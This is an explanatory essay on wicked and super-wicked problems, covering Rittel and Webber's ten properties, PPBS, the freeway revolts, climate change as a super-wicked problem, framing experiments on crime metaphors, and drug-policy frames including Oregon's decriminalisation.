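# Wicked and super-wicked problems: framing, authority and evidence under time pressure

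## What wicked and super-wicked problems are, and where the ideas came from

A wicked problem is a problem with no definitive formulation and no final test of a solution. Poverty and street crime are common examples: people disagree about what is wrong, each account suggests a different remedy, and nobody can check conclusively whether a remedy is correct. A tame problem, such as a chess puzzle or an equation, has a complete statement and a solution that a competent person can recognise as correct. Horst Rittel, a professor of the science of design at the University of California, Berkeley, was using the term "wicked problem" by 1967. He and Melvin Webber, a professor of city planning there, set out the idea in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), which became the standard source. They listed ten properties of wicked problems and concluded that the search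 for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail.

Four scholars of environmental policy later described super-wicked problems, a harder kind of wicked problem. In these, time is running out, central authority is weak or absent, the people seeking a solution also cause the problem, and policy discounts the future irrationally. The scholars' main example was climate change.

### Planning in steps

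Rittel and Webber were arguing against systems analysis, the general name for the rational planning methods that American government had adopted during the previous decade. An analyst was supposed to stand back from a problem, consider the whole system around it, and look for the plan that made the best use of resources. In *On the Planning Crisis*, a talk he gave in Karlsruhe in 1971, Rittel laid out the procedure in eight steps: understand the problem, gather information, analyse it, generate solutions, assess them and pick the best, implement it, test it, and modify it if necessary. He remarked that every textbook on the subject opened with some version of this list.

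Operations research, the mathematical study of how to schedule work and allocate resources, could fill in the later steps. The analyst lists the possible plans, states the constraints that rule some of them out, and chooses a measure of effectiveness *M*(*x*, *c*), where *x* is a plan and *c* is the set of conditions the planner cannot control. The task is then to find the permitted *x* that makes *M* as large as possible.

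Suppose a city wants to route a freeway. Then *x* is a route, *c* includes the future growth of traffic, and *M* might be the minutes drivers save for each dollar spent. A computer can find the best route on that measure. If *M* also subtracts something for every family that loses its home, a different route may be best. The mathematics does not determine which *M* to use. Rittel and Webber objected to optimisation because someone has already made the important decisions by the time the search begins.

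Rittel acknowledged the method's successes, and thought that neither NASA's missions nor the big defence systems would have existed without it. The trouble started when governments applied it to urban renewal, health and law enforcement. By 1971 he was describing a "severe hangover" in the United States, with agencies cutting or cancelling large projects and thousands of aerospace analysts losing their jobs.

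The most ambitious transfer was in the federal budget. In the summer of 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered the civilian agencies to adopt the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, or PPBS, which the Department of Defense had used since the early 1960s. Held (1966) explained in *PPBS comes to Washington* that each agency had to define its main objectives, analyse alternative ways of pursuing them, and plan its spending for the long term as well as the coming year. Most agencies first used the system in May 1966, in their rough plans for a fiscal year that began fourteen months later.

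The Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) did not last. Rittel and Webber cited the difficulty of making it work as evidence that finding goals is an "extraordinarily obstinate task", and that reading has some support from inside government. Drawing on ten years in the federal budget office, Havens (1977) wrote in *Looking Back at PPBS* that few programmes have costs or benefits that anyone can compute precisely, and that people often do not even agree which effects are costs and which are benefits.

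But Havens gave more mundane reasons for the failure of PPBS. Its promoters started without adequate planning, never joined the new process to the existing budget, and shut out the budget staff who knew how money was allocated. After the government cancelled the formal instructions, those same staff went on analysing costs, benefits and trade-offs as part of their ordinary work. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 then required projections five years ahead. Havens also thought that hardly anyone responsible had expected a computer to replace political judgment; the aim was to give politicians better information. So PPBS is weaker evidence for Rittel and Webber than they made it out to be, because piecemeal analysis of particular choices survived even though the comprehensive system for ranking public goals failed.

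### The revolt of the clients

Rittel and Webber were also concerned with public anger, and their article opens with it. They wrote that clients were rejecting the professionals' school programmes, redevelopment schemes, policing, welfare administration and highway locations. They found the timing odd, since the social professions seemed at last to be getting good at their jobs.

The highway protests were easy to follow from Berkeley, because the first had happened across the bay in San Francisco. The city's planning map, drawn in 1948 and adopted in 1951, showed ten freeways crossing the city. According to KQED's *What Would San Francisco Have Looked Like Without the Freeway Revolt*, the city built two of them with little opposition. Then neighbourhood groups organised against the rest, and in 1959 they gave the Board of Supervisors a petition with 30,000 signatures.

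Revolts followed across the country, and *The Freeway Revolts* (Crockett, 2025) describes what provoked them. By the early 1960s federal highway building and urban renewal were forcing more than 70,000 families a year out of their homes, most of them non-white. Urban renewal alone displaced more than a million people between 1959 and mid-1971. Some of the revolts succeeded. In Boston a multiracial coalition fought the extension of Interstate 95 through the city until Governor Francis Sargent cancelled it in December 1972. In New Orleans, well-connected preservationists and white residents stopped an expressway through the French Quarter, while another highway went through the Tremé, a historic Black neighbourhood, and took about 100 homes and 100 businesses. Many residents of the Tremé said they had not known of the plan, and no federal law yet required a public meeting.

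Rittel and Webber's explanation was that the professions had already solved the easy problems. Earlier engineers and planners had paved the streets, piped in clean water and built sewers. Nearly everyone wanted these things, so efficiency was a sufficient test of the work. By the 1960s people were asking who gained and who lost, and the professions could not answer with the ways of thinking and working they had borrowed from science and engineering.

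The highway cases support part of this. A route that was a good solution for a commuter was a disaster for the family living under it, and no traffic study could settle that conflict. The cases fit less well with the claim that such problems resist definition. The families in the Tremé could have defined their problem in a sentence, but they had no say in the decision. That was a fault in who held power, and a clearer understanding of the road would not have corrected it.

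### From a seminar to ten properties

*Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967), a guest editorial of barely two pages in the journal *Management Science*, was the first publication to use the phrase. C. West Churchman, a systems theorist at Berkeley, had heard the idea from Rittel at a seminar. Rittel used the term for social problems that are badly formulated, where the information is confusing, the clients and decision makers have conflicting values, and the effects on the whole system are hard to follow.

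Churchman was interested in the ethics of his own profession. Operations researchers would solve a manageable piece of a wicked problem and leave the rest to a manager. In his view this tamed only the growl, so that "the wicked problem no longer shows its teeth before it bites." He proposed the rule that anyone who tries to tame part of a wicked problem, but not the whole, does wrong. He doubted that an honest analyst could avoid this by telling the manager what the model leaves out, because after months of data collection and a large computer program, the manager will believe that most of the problem is under control. Taken literally, Churchman's rule would forbid nearly all useful analysis, since nobody ever tames the whole problem, but his worry about false reassurance is harder to dismiss.

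Rittel and Webber developed the idea over the next six years. An early version went to a panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Boston in December 1969. Two years later, in Karlsruhe, Rittel listed eleven properties. Rittel and Webber (1972) circulated the text as a Berkeley working paper. The final article appeared in *Policy Sciences* in 1973 with ten properties, because they had merged one of the eleven (that every statement of the problem is already a statement of a solution) into the first.

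The word "wicked" has caused trouble ever since. Churchman had written of the "mischievous and even evil quality" of these problems. Rittel and Webber used the word in a sense close to "malignant", as of a tumour, "vicious", as in "vicious circle", or "tricky", and said they did not mean that the problems were evil or that social systems had bad intent. They did keep some of Churchman's moral criticism but directed it at planners, arguing that it was objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as tame or to tame it too early.

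Five of the ten properties concern defining the problem and judging answers to it. The numbers are Rittel and Webber's own.

- Property 1: a wicked problem has no definitive formulation.
- Property 3: solutions are good or bad, or better or worse, but never true or false.
- Property 6: nobody can list all the possible solutions, or all the moves a planner may make.
- Property 8: one can regard every wicked problem as a symptom of another problem.
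- Property 9: several explanations fit the same problem, and the choice among them determines the remedy.

The other five concern testing a solution and knowing when to stop.

- Property 2: a wicked problem has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
- Property 4: a solution has no immediate test and no ultimate one, because its consequences keep arriving.
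- Property 5: every attempt is a one-shot operation that leaves traces nobody can undo.
- Property 7: every wicked problem is essentially unique, so what worked elsewhere may not work here.
- Property 10: the planner has no right to be wrong, and answers for the consequences of a mistake.

A chess problem has none of these difficulties. The player knows what counts as checkmate and can try a line of play, see it fail and set the pieces up again without leaving anyone else worse off.

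The list rested on a more general argument, which Rittel presented to the Karlsruhe audience as four paradoxes. He took rational behaviour to mean trying to anticipate the consequences of one's actions. The first paradox is that a rational person can never begin, because tracing consequences takes time and money, so the consequences of tracing them should be traced first, and so on without end. The second is that a person who had somehow begun could never finish, because every consequence has further consequences. The third is that consequences become less certain the further they lie in the future, so tracing them further gives less guidance about what to do today. The fourth is that a complete model would have to contain itself, because the analyst's model affects which consequences the analyst sees.

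The first and last of these are a problem only for a planner who insists on complete foresight, since an ordinary planner starts from a rough guess and revises it. The second and third apply to anyone who has to decide how far to carry a forecast. The second reappears in the 1973 article as the lack of a stopping rule.

Rittel and Webber also made an argument that lists of the ten properties tend to leave out. Even a planner who could foresee everything would need to know which outcome was best, and they held that a society of many groups with different values has no agreed measure of that. Economists had found no formula for social welfare that all sides would accept. Handing the decision to experts would not help either, since in their view the expert is also a political player, promoting one private vision of the good over others. They briefly proposed that planning should be a process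 of argument in which a picture of the problem and of the solution emerge together.

Rittel and Webber also wrote that wicked problems include nearly all public policy issues, from confronting crime to adjusting a tax rate. They did not say how many of the ten properties a problem must have to count as wicked, or to what degree. Such a broad category is a useful warning to planners, but they cannot use it to decide which of their problems deserve the most caution.

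### Super-wicked problems

That breadth was the starting point for the later term. Levin, Cashore, Bernstein and Auld introduced "super wicked" in a 2007 paper and developed it five years later in the same journal that had published Rittel and Webber. Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, observed that "wicked" arguably describes most policy problems, and proposed four further features to mark off a smaller class of global environmental ones. For climate change they come to this:

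- Time is running out: the harm grows more acute with each year of delay, and at some point action comes too late to prevent the worst of it.
- Those seeking to end the problem also cause it: the people who campaign for lower emissions also heat their homes, travel and buy goods, and so add to them.
- Central authority is weak or absent: no body can order cuts everywhere, so any response needs coordination among states, industries and levels of government.
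- Policy discounts the future irrationally: governments accept that the danger is grave and still postpone the cuts, because the costs of cutting fall now.

Health care was the contrasting example for the first feature, that time is running out. The US effort to bring in universal coverage failed in 1993, and its supporters lost years but were able to regroup and try again under President Obama. With climate change, greenhouse gases accumulate while the losing side regroups. This extends Rittel and Webber's fifth property, that every attempt at a solution is one-shot, because failing to make an attempt is also irreversible.

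The second feature is easy to overstate. Levin and colleagues supported it with figures for the United States, where homes produced roughly 17 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions and passenger vehicles 20 per cent. Well over half came from industry, commerce, freight and other sources, for which a list of the largest emitters is more helpful than "everyone causes it". Levin and colleagues presented the fourth feature as partly a result of the other three, and compared it to a smoker who knows the risks and lights up anyway. In an article from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2021), Cashore describes this feature as policies discounting the future "irrationally based on scientific evidence", which at least gives a standard for calling the discounting irrational.

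Richard Lazarus, an American scholar of environmental law, took up the term between the two papers. Lazarus (2009), in *Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change*, gave three features where Levin and colleagues have four. His first is that time is not costless: the longer a society waits, the harder the problem becomes. Levin and colleagues' "time is running out" instead suggests a deadline. They cited an estimate from 2006 that the world had about ten years to bring emissions to a peak. Emissions did not peak in that time, and Lazarus's wording still makes sense after 2016 in a way that a missed deadline does not.

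Lazarus's second feature is that those best placed to address the problem both caused it and have the least immediate incentive to act, which describes rich and powerful emitters more than every concerned citizen. The third is that no framework of government suits a problem so large in space and time. He did not list irrational discounting separately, although short-term thinking was his main concern in the article. Climate law imposes costs now for benefits that may be decades or centuries away, so later politicians will be tempted to undo it. He and Levin's group therefore favoured policies that are hard to reverse, but disagreed about whether to begin with one large law or with small steps that grow.

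In *The Super Wicked Problem of Donald Trump*, Lazarus later judged the prospects far less promising than he had hoped in 2009, and treated Trump's election as an expression of the problem's super-wicked nature. This stretches the term considerably, because if an election result counts as a symptom of the four features, it is hard to think of a political setback that would not.

### Evidence-based policy

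Evidence-based policy means choosing policies by systematic findings about their effects, as when a city adopts a job-training scheme because people who went through a similar one elsewhere earned more afterwards. Most of the ten properties can make such findings harder to gather. If the problem has no agreed formulation and several explanations fit it (properties 1 and 9), it is unclear which effects to measure. If consequences keep arriving and every trial has lasting effects (4 and 5), the measurements come late and the trial may harm people. If each case is unique (7), the result from the other city may not carry over. Property 3 matters even when findings are available, since two people can accept the same finding about earnings and still disagree about whether the scheme was good. The features that Levin and colleagues added mainly make it harder to act on findings. A missing authority,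 a public that shares in causing the harm and a habit of postponement can all block a policy whose effects nobody disputes. Time pressure shortens the period for study and also makes it more harmful to wait for the results. In climate policy, the obstacles to acting on findings have been more visible than the obstacles to gathering them. Levin and colleagues described the science as well developed and coherent, but reported in the same article that emissions were still accelerating after twenty years of international and domestic effort.

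## How the definition of a problem decides which evidence counts

A city council that wants an evidence-based policy on poverty must first decide what to gather evidence about. If its members think people are poor because they lack skills, they will consider training schemes, and their researchers will compare the earnings of people who did and did not take the training. If the members think illness keeps people out of work, the researchers will count sick days and clinic visits instead. Each team could do excellent work that is of no use to the other.

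The two councils have different frames. A frame describes what is wrong in a situation, what causes it and therefore what would help. Anyone who accepts the frame accepts a cause, and the cause suggests a remedy. The remedy they choose determines which data are worth paying for, and they then interpret those data with the cause already in mind.

### The poverty regress

Rittel and Webber used poverty to explain the first property of wicked problems, that they have no definitive formulation. Poverty is partly low income, they wrote, but low income might result from a weak regional economy or a workforce without the right skills. If skills are lacking, the problem includes the schools, and somebody has to ask where in the school system the fault lies. If the cause is poor health, the search moves to the health services. If the search stops at mental health, the remedy is better mental health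 services, which may mean more community centres, better treatment in the existing centres, or better training for their therapists. At each stage, stating the problem more exactly also states more exactly what to do.

Rittel and Webber concluded that a planner who wanted all the relevant information in advance would need a list of every conceivable solution, because each solution raises its own questions. A planner can get round this by starting from a guess and revising it. A council might begin with a training scheme, find that many trainees drop out through illness, and add health to its list of questions. The first data set will be incomplete, but the second need not have the same gaps.

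The regress also runs upwards. Under property 8, one can treat street crime as a symptom of moral decay, permissiveness, poverty, wealth or lack of opportunity, and each of those as a symptom of something larger. Rittel and Webber thought that no logical rule fixes the right level. People in an organisation tend to place the problem below their own level, so a police chief asked to describe the force's problems will probably ask for better equipment. Problems defined at a high level are hard to act on, but solving them at a low level can do harm. For example, an office that computerises its paperwork saves money but becomes harder to reorganise. Low-level remedies are also much the easiest to evaluate, since anyone can compare the cost of the paperwork before and after. A government that funds whatever has the best evidence will therefore tend to fund small remedies, whether or not larger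 ones would work.

As in the freeway example, somebody must choose the possible plans and the measure before an optimisation can begin. Rittel and Webber called this "the wicked part of the problem", and it is hardest when the plans bring different kinds of benefit. Suppose a council has $1 million. Spending it on training would lift 100 people out of poverty. Spending it on a clinic would lift 60 people out of poverty and prevent five deaths. If the measure counts only people who leave poverty, training scores 100 and the clinic scores 60. If each death prevented counts for as much as *w* people leaving poverty, the clinic scores 60 + 5*w*, which is higher than 100 when *w* is greater than 8. Better data would make the 100, the 60 and the five more accurate, but would not determine *w*. This is what property 3, that solutions are better or worse and never true or false, means in practice.

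If the analyst listed only training schemes as possible plans, the clinic would never enter the calculation. Rittel and Webber's Property 6 is that nobody can prove such a list complete. Their own list for street crime included disarming the police, giving free loot to would-be thieves, and repealing the laws that make marijuana use or car theft a crime, which "would reduce crime by changing definitions". Most of these are jokes, but the last is a serious warning about using crime figures to measure success.

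The policy theorist Carol Bacchi thinks the word "wicked" discourages people from examining how a problem is framed. Those who call obesity or climate change a wicked problem may admit that it is complex, but they still treat it as a fixed thing that exists before anyone describes it. She would rather ask how people have represented the problem and what political effects that has had. Drawing on an article by Marlon Barbehön, she adds that a "tame" label can be just as misleading, because officials then treat the problem as routine and nobody contests its definition. The council's training scheme fits this description, because measuring only earnings makes it look like an ordinary technical exercise.

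### Crime in the streets and three ways to save a hypothesis

Street crime was also Rittel and Webber's example for property 9, on rival explanations. Theirs included both "not enough police" and "too many police". A scientist would hope to eliminate one of them by a test of this form:

- If hypothesis *H* is true and conditions *C* hold, effect *E* must occur.
- Conditions *C* hold, and *E* does not occur.
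- Therefore *H* is false.

In their example, *H* is the claim that increasing the police force reduces crime in the streets. A city hires more officers. Over the following years arrests go up, and offences also go up, but slightly more slowly than the gross national product. Has *E* occurred? A critic of the police will answer that there are more offences than before. A supporter can point to the arrests and claim success. Even if both agree that *E* has not occurred, the supporter can still save *H* by arguing one of the following:

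- Crime would have risen even more without the extra officers.
- An unusual influx of criminals made this city an exception.
- It is too soon to see the effect.

These replies dispute different parts of the test. The claim that crime would have risen more changes *E* from "fewer offences than before" to "fewer offences than there would have been". Citing the influx amounts to claiming that *C* did not hold. "Too soon" leaves *H*, *C* and *E* unchanged but postpones the date by which *E* should be observed. Rittel and Webber called such explanations nonscientific, which is too harsh, since any of them may be true. Laboratory scientists say similar things when an experiment goes wrong, which is one reason critics think the 1973 article oversimplified science.

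Supporters can legitimately defend a policy against unfavourable evidence by adding a claim that can be checked and may turn out to be false. Suppose a city hires more police and offences rise from 10,000 to 10,800 a year. If crime rose by 15 per cent in similar cities that hired nobody, the city could have expected about 11,500 offences, and a supporter has a good case that the new officers prevented about 700. If crime rose by only 3 per cent elsewhere, the city could have expected 10,300, and this defence fails. If the supporter blames an influx of offenders, arrest records should show a larger share of people new to the city. The reply that it is too soon to judge is fair if the supporter set the waiting time before seeing the results, and weak if they extend it every year.

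A supporter of *H* is being evasive if they will not name any result that would count against it, or if they apply the excuse only to unwelcome results. A police chief who blames an influx of criminals when crime rises should also ask, when crime falls, whether some criminals have moved away. The appeal to arrests is evasive for a different reason. More officers can make more arrests even when the number of crimes stays the same, so arrests would probably rise whether or not *H* is true, and the rise is not evidence for either side.

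Rittel and Webber concluded that nobody can put *H* to a crucial test, and that the choice of explanation is arbitrary in the logical sense. The first claim is reasonable, because no single result forces a determined person to give up *H*, but the second does not follow. Someone whose attempts to rescue *H* have failed three checks in a row can still believe it, but only by making more assumptions than the rival explanations need. Experiments can test Rittel and Webber's psychological claim that people choose the explanation that best fits their intentions and the actions available to them.

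### A beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half the readers were told that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, but all saw the same crime figures. In an earlier survey, 28 people had said how they would deal with a real beast and a real virus. They would hunt down the beast and cage or kill it, and they would fight the virus by finding its source, developing a vaccine and teaching better hygiene. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore expected the beast metaphor to lead readers to police and prisons, and the virus metaphor to lead them to social reform.

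Among 485 students, 74 per cent of those whose report described crime as a beast proposed enforcement, against 56 per cent of those whose report described it as a virus. In an online version with 253 people, the two reports differed by only one word, and the figures were 71 and 54 per cent. When the students underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 3 per cent chose the metaphor, and most of the others chose the crime statistics. In another version, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, and the two groups no longer differed in their proposals.

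In the experiment that matters most for the use of evidence, 178 people read a report that called crime either a beast or a virus, then chose one subject to investigate: schools and youth programmes, the economy, the police, or the prisons. Of those who had read about a beast, 40 per cent chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read about a virus. The metaphor made no difference when it came at the end of the report, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky inferred that an early metaphor changes how people understand what follows. For example, readers would understand a city's weakened defences differently depending on whether they had read about a beast or a virus. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* reported a second set of experiments, in which the metaphor influenced even people who could not remember it.

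Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) did not find the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*. They ran one experiment in the Netherlands with 253 people and three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026. Participants ranked five policies, as in the second set of experiments, and some read a plain version that described crime as a "problem". The choice of word made no difference in any experiment. In the first two, participants also ranked the policies before reading the report, and simply reading about rising crime made them favour enforcement more. On a scale from 0 (both top choices were reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement), the average in the first American experiment rose from 0.75 to 1.15.

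Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) by reclassifying one of the five policies, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement because 35 people surveyed had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). In 2014 a new group of 242 people rated it 37. With the policy counted as reform, a small effect appeared in the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and a new one by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, with 34 per cent of the beast readers choosing enforcement, against 30 per cent of the virus readers.

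By itself, this looks like a police chief switching from counting offences to counting arrests. But the psychologists then ran an experiment without the ambiguous policy, and its result could have gone against them. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and school reform. Among those who read about crime as a beast, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent of those who read about it as a virus. This effect of about 8 points was less than half the size of the 2011 effect, which was 18 to 22 points. In 2011 the metaphor had moved opinion by more than the gap between Republicans and Democrats, but in the new experiment that gap was 22 points.

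Other studies found a small effect or none. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) asked 115 students and graduates in Germany the original open question. About a quarter of them proposed enforcement and reform in equal measure. When the researchers counted these mixed answers as the original experiment had, the metaphor had no statistically significant effect. When they left them out, the effect was significant, but only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the expected direction alone. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* found that support for a policy on loan fraud was much the same whether people read the fraud described as an "enemy", a "virus" or an "issue".

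Flusberg, Holmes, Thibodeau and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on framing. Two of the meta-analyses they cite, which pool the results of many experiments, found correlations of only 0.07 and 0.09 between using a metaphor and persuading people. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Flusberg and colleagues also argue that responding to a frame is sensible, because a speaker's choice of words carries information. Someone who hears a city official call crime a virus may reasonably suspect that the official knows something about how it spreads.

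A single word, then, has little effect on which remedy people choose. Whether it changes what they want to find out is less certain, because these later experiments all asked about policies or attitudes, and the finding about what people investigate depends on one experiment with 178 participants. Unlike a word in an invented report, frames in government are also backed by departments, budgets and job descriptions, so a police force will collect arrest figures whatever metaphor the mayor uses.

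### Councillors reading figures they dislike

People who make policy often have a frame long before they see any data. In November 2014 a team of political scientists sent a survey to all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, whose councils are responsible for schools, roads and rehabilitation after injury, and 954 replied. The councillors first said whether they thought public or private suppliers should provide public services. Later they saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and had to decide which school performed better. The question had one right answer, which they could find by turning the raw numbers into percentages. At one school 84 per cent of parents were satisfied, and at the other 75 per cent were.

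Some of the councillors saw the schools labelled "School A" and "School B". About three-quarters of them answered correctly, and their views on public services made no difference. Others saw the same figures with the schools labelled "public" and "private". In this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, the councillors with the strongest views answered correctly 84 to 98 per cent of the time when the figures supported those views, and 38 to 61 per cent of the time when the figures contradicted them.

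A third experiment gave councillors one, three or five sets of figures comparing two rehabilitation centres, all favouring the same centre. The political scientists expected the bias to shrink as the evidence accumulated, but when the private centre was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors at the two ends of the scale widened from 28 to 50 percentage points. This was mainly because councillors who liked the correct answer became better at finding it. Only one of the four statistical comparisons showed a significant widening, so the safer conclusion is that the extra evidence did not reduce the bias.

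The figures were invented, and the survey had no "don't know" option. A councillor who had seen poor private schools might also have relied on that experience, although the question asked only about the figures. Ordinary Danes who took the same survey showed a similar bias. The errors still matter for property 3, because Rittel and Webber were describing people who agree on the facts and judge them differently, whereas these councillors disagreed about which of two percentages was larger.

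Flusberg and colleagues report that framing effects often shrink when people must explain their reasoning before they decide. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* tested this approach by requiring Danish local politicians and members of the public to justify how they read information about schools and care for the elderly. The requirement did less to correct the politicians' readings than the public's.

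### Whether more research prolongs a dispute

Daniel Sarewitz (2004) argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that more research can prolong a dispute even when everyone interprets it honestly. Nature is so complex that good science can produce sound facts that support several positions, and each side picks the facts that make sense of its own interests and values. Disciplines also favour different facts. Climate change can be defined as a problem of energy, public health, biodiversity or economic development, and each definition requires different experts. Sarewitz concluded that much of what people call scientific uncertainty is a lack of coherence between the disciplines' bodies of knowledge, which more research within each discipline will not remove.

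Sarewitz's comparison was the American presidential election of 2000, which depended on Florida. George W. Bush's certified lead over Al Gore there was 537 votes out of almost six million. Officials had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted because they seemed to show no vote or more than one. Sarewitz imagined handing the count to disinterested experts. Statisticians would estimate the error rates of the voting machines, engineers would study the punch cards and psychologists the layout of the ballots, and they would then disagree about what makes a vote valid. An unofficial recount for the *Miami Herald* found that either man could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing the true number, and people accepted the result because they accepted the procedure.

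This is a good argument against expecting a vote count to settle which counting rule to use. But evidence would have helped a great deal in Florida once someone had fixed the rule, because careful counters following it would have reached nearly the same total. The election was also extremely close. If Bush had led by 100,000 votes, the choice between reasonable rules would hardly have mattered, and many policy disputes include some findings that similarly hold under any reasonable definition of the problem.

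Climate science is the usual example of research that made a political controversy worse. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) pointed out that the controversy was more bitter after 20 years and $25 billion of government research than it had ever been. But it also blamed the failure of the Copenhagen climate conference and partisanship in Congress, so the timing is weak evidence of the research's effect. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, offers the more convincing explanation that in many such disputes people are really arguing about capitalism and the environment, the meaning of risk, or the role of experts in a democracy. Arguing about the science is a poor substitute, partly because it tends to exclude people without credentials.

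In the early 1980s the United States Environmental Protection Agency considered loosening its limits on the lead that refiners could add to petrol. One disputed question was how much of the lead in people's bodies came from car exhausts, since they also took it in from paint, food and water. A national health survey had tested thousands of blood samples between 1976 and 1980. Over those years the average lead level fell by more than a third, closely following the fall in the amount refiners used. The agency tightened the limits in 1982, and from 1986 it cut the permitted amount by a further nine-tenths.

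The blood tests settled a link in the causal chain that refiners had used to resist the limits and health officials had used to defend them, but not what cleaner petrol was worth. Sarewitz holds that people must argue out the values in a dispute politically before science can help. With lead, people already largely agreed on the values, because nobody thought it good for a child to have lead in the blood. Steen and colleagues' dispute with Thibodeau and Boroditsky narrowed for a similar reason. Steen's team had published its data, so both sides could examine the same answers and identify the one policy on which the result depended.

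### Drugs as a problem of crime, health or rights

Drug policy has all of these difficulties. In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan declared a war on drugs, with smugglers, dealers and users as the enemy. The accompanying policies imposed longer sentences, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky noted in 2011 that the American incarceration rate had more than quadrupled since then. Someone who sees drugs as a crime problem can read that increase as a sign that the law is working, while someone who sees a violation of rights reads it as a measure of the damage. The increase has no fixed meaning for someone who sees drugs as a health problem, although health researchers find that people who have just left prison run a high risk of a fatal overdose.

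| Frame | What is wrong | Remedy | Figures to collect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | People sell and use illegal drugs because the law does not deter them | Policing and longer sentences | Arrests, drug seizures, street prices, reoffending | Deaths and illness among users |
| Health | People become dependent, and the supply is dangerous | Treatment, clean needles, drugs that reverse an overdose | Overdose deaths, HIV infections, time in treatment | Disorder and theft in the neighbourhood |
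| Rights | The state punishes private conduct, and does so unequally | Ending penalties for possession, clearing criminal records | Searches, arrests and sentences by race, jobs lost because of a record | Harm to users and their families that has nothing to do with the law |

Some of these figures are useful as evidence only within the frame that produced them. If a government repeals its law against drug possession, recorded possession offences fall to zero even if drug use does not fall. Rittel and Webber's joke about marijuana is therefore a real objection to comparing recorded drug crime between a place that punishes possession and one that does not. Wording also affects what people think causes a problem. In an experiment that Flusberg and colleagues describe, people were more likely to accept biological causes of addiction when they read that it was a "brain disease" than when they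 read that it was a "demon".

Some findings hold whichever frame is right. Overdoses killed more than 100,000 people a year in the United States from 2021 to 2023, and most of the deaths involved fentanyl or a similar synthetic opioid. Randomised trials have found that methadone keeps heroin-dependent people in treatment and reduces their heroin use. Black and white Americans use marijuana at similar rates, but the police arrest Black Americans for possession far more often. Researchers looked for each of these facts because of a particular frame, but supporters of the other frames have to accept them too. A police chief who wants less heroin on the streets has a reason to support methadone, and a campaigner for the right to use drugs has to admit that changing the law does not by itself make the supply less poisonous.

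The frames conflicted directly in Oregon, where voters ended criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs, starting in February 2021. Overdose deaths then rose steeply. Opponents blamed the law, while its defenders replied that fentanyl had been spreading through Oregon's drug supply in the same period. This defence resembles the appeal to an influx of criminals in Rittel and Webber's example. It is legitimate because it can be checked against laboratory records of seized drugs, which show when fentanyl became common in each state. Analysts who allowed for that timing found no clear effect of the law on deaths. The state legislature still made possession a crime again in 2024. Many people in Oregon had also been complaining about drug use in public, and comparing overdose deaths could not address those complaints.

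## What can be learned by trying a policy

Oregon's legislature undid the law after about three and a half years, which looks like trial and error. Rittel and Webber argued that governments cannot learn this way, because a state cannot give people back the years they lived under a policy and may not be able to establish what the policy did.

### Why a freeway is not an experiment

Rittel and Webber used freeways as their main example of property 5, that every solution is a one-shot operation. They wrote that nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. By the time planners discover their mistake, they have spent the money and changed many people's lives, and any attempt to repair the damage creates new wicked problems. Rittel and Webber thought the same of nearly all public services. Pupils who go through an experimental curriculum, for instance, carry its effects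 into adulthood.

Correcting a policy can be expensive and may not undo the harm. Boston's elevated Central Artery, finished in 1959, forced about 20,000 people out of their homes. The state later replaced it with a tunnel in a project known as the Big Dig, which ran until 2007 and cost nearly $15 billion, but this did not restore the old neighbourhoods.

Even a government willing to bear the consequences of its mistakes has to recognise when it has made one. Under property 4, a policy's consequences keep arriving, and a late one may be bad enough to outweigh all the early benefits. Nobody can trace all of a policy's effects on everyone.

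Property 7, that each problem is essentially unique, limits what one place can learn from another. A city planning a subway may resemble San Francisco in its downtown and the layout of its lines, yet differ in commuting habits or in where people live, and that difference may matter more than all the similarities. Rittel and Webber argued that however much two cities have in common, a planner can never be sure that an overlooked difference isn't decisive.

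Under property 10, planners can be blamed when their solutions fail, because other people live with the results. Rittel and Webber contrasted this with science, citing the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific solutions are hypotheses offered for refutation. Scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis fails, provided that the colleague followed the rules. Because wicked problems have no stopping rule (property 2), a critic can always say that planners should have studied the problem further.

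If all five properties held without exception, evidence-based policy would be close to impossible.

### The critics' reply

The philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos (2025) answer these claims in *De lömska lömska problemen* ("The wicked, wicked problems"). They point out that a city can correct a badly built freeway. Every freeway is unique, but so is every patient, and medicine works because patients are similar enough for doctors to learn from one case about the next. Nobody could build San Francisco's subway from Stockholm's drawings, but its designers could still learn a good deal from Stockholm. On the missing stopping rule, they note that researchers run out of time and money on trivial problems as well as complex ones.

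They reply to property 4 that the consequences of any action spread indefinitely. Philosophers already discuss this, under the name "cluelessness", as a difficulty for anyone who judges acts by their results. Rittel and Webber gave no reason to think that it affects only one category of problems. If it made learning from a policy impossible, it would also make learning from a medical treatment impossible.

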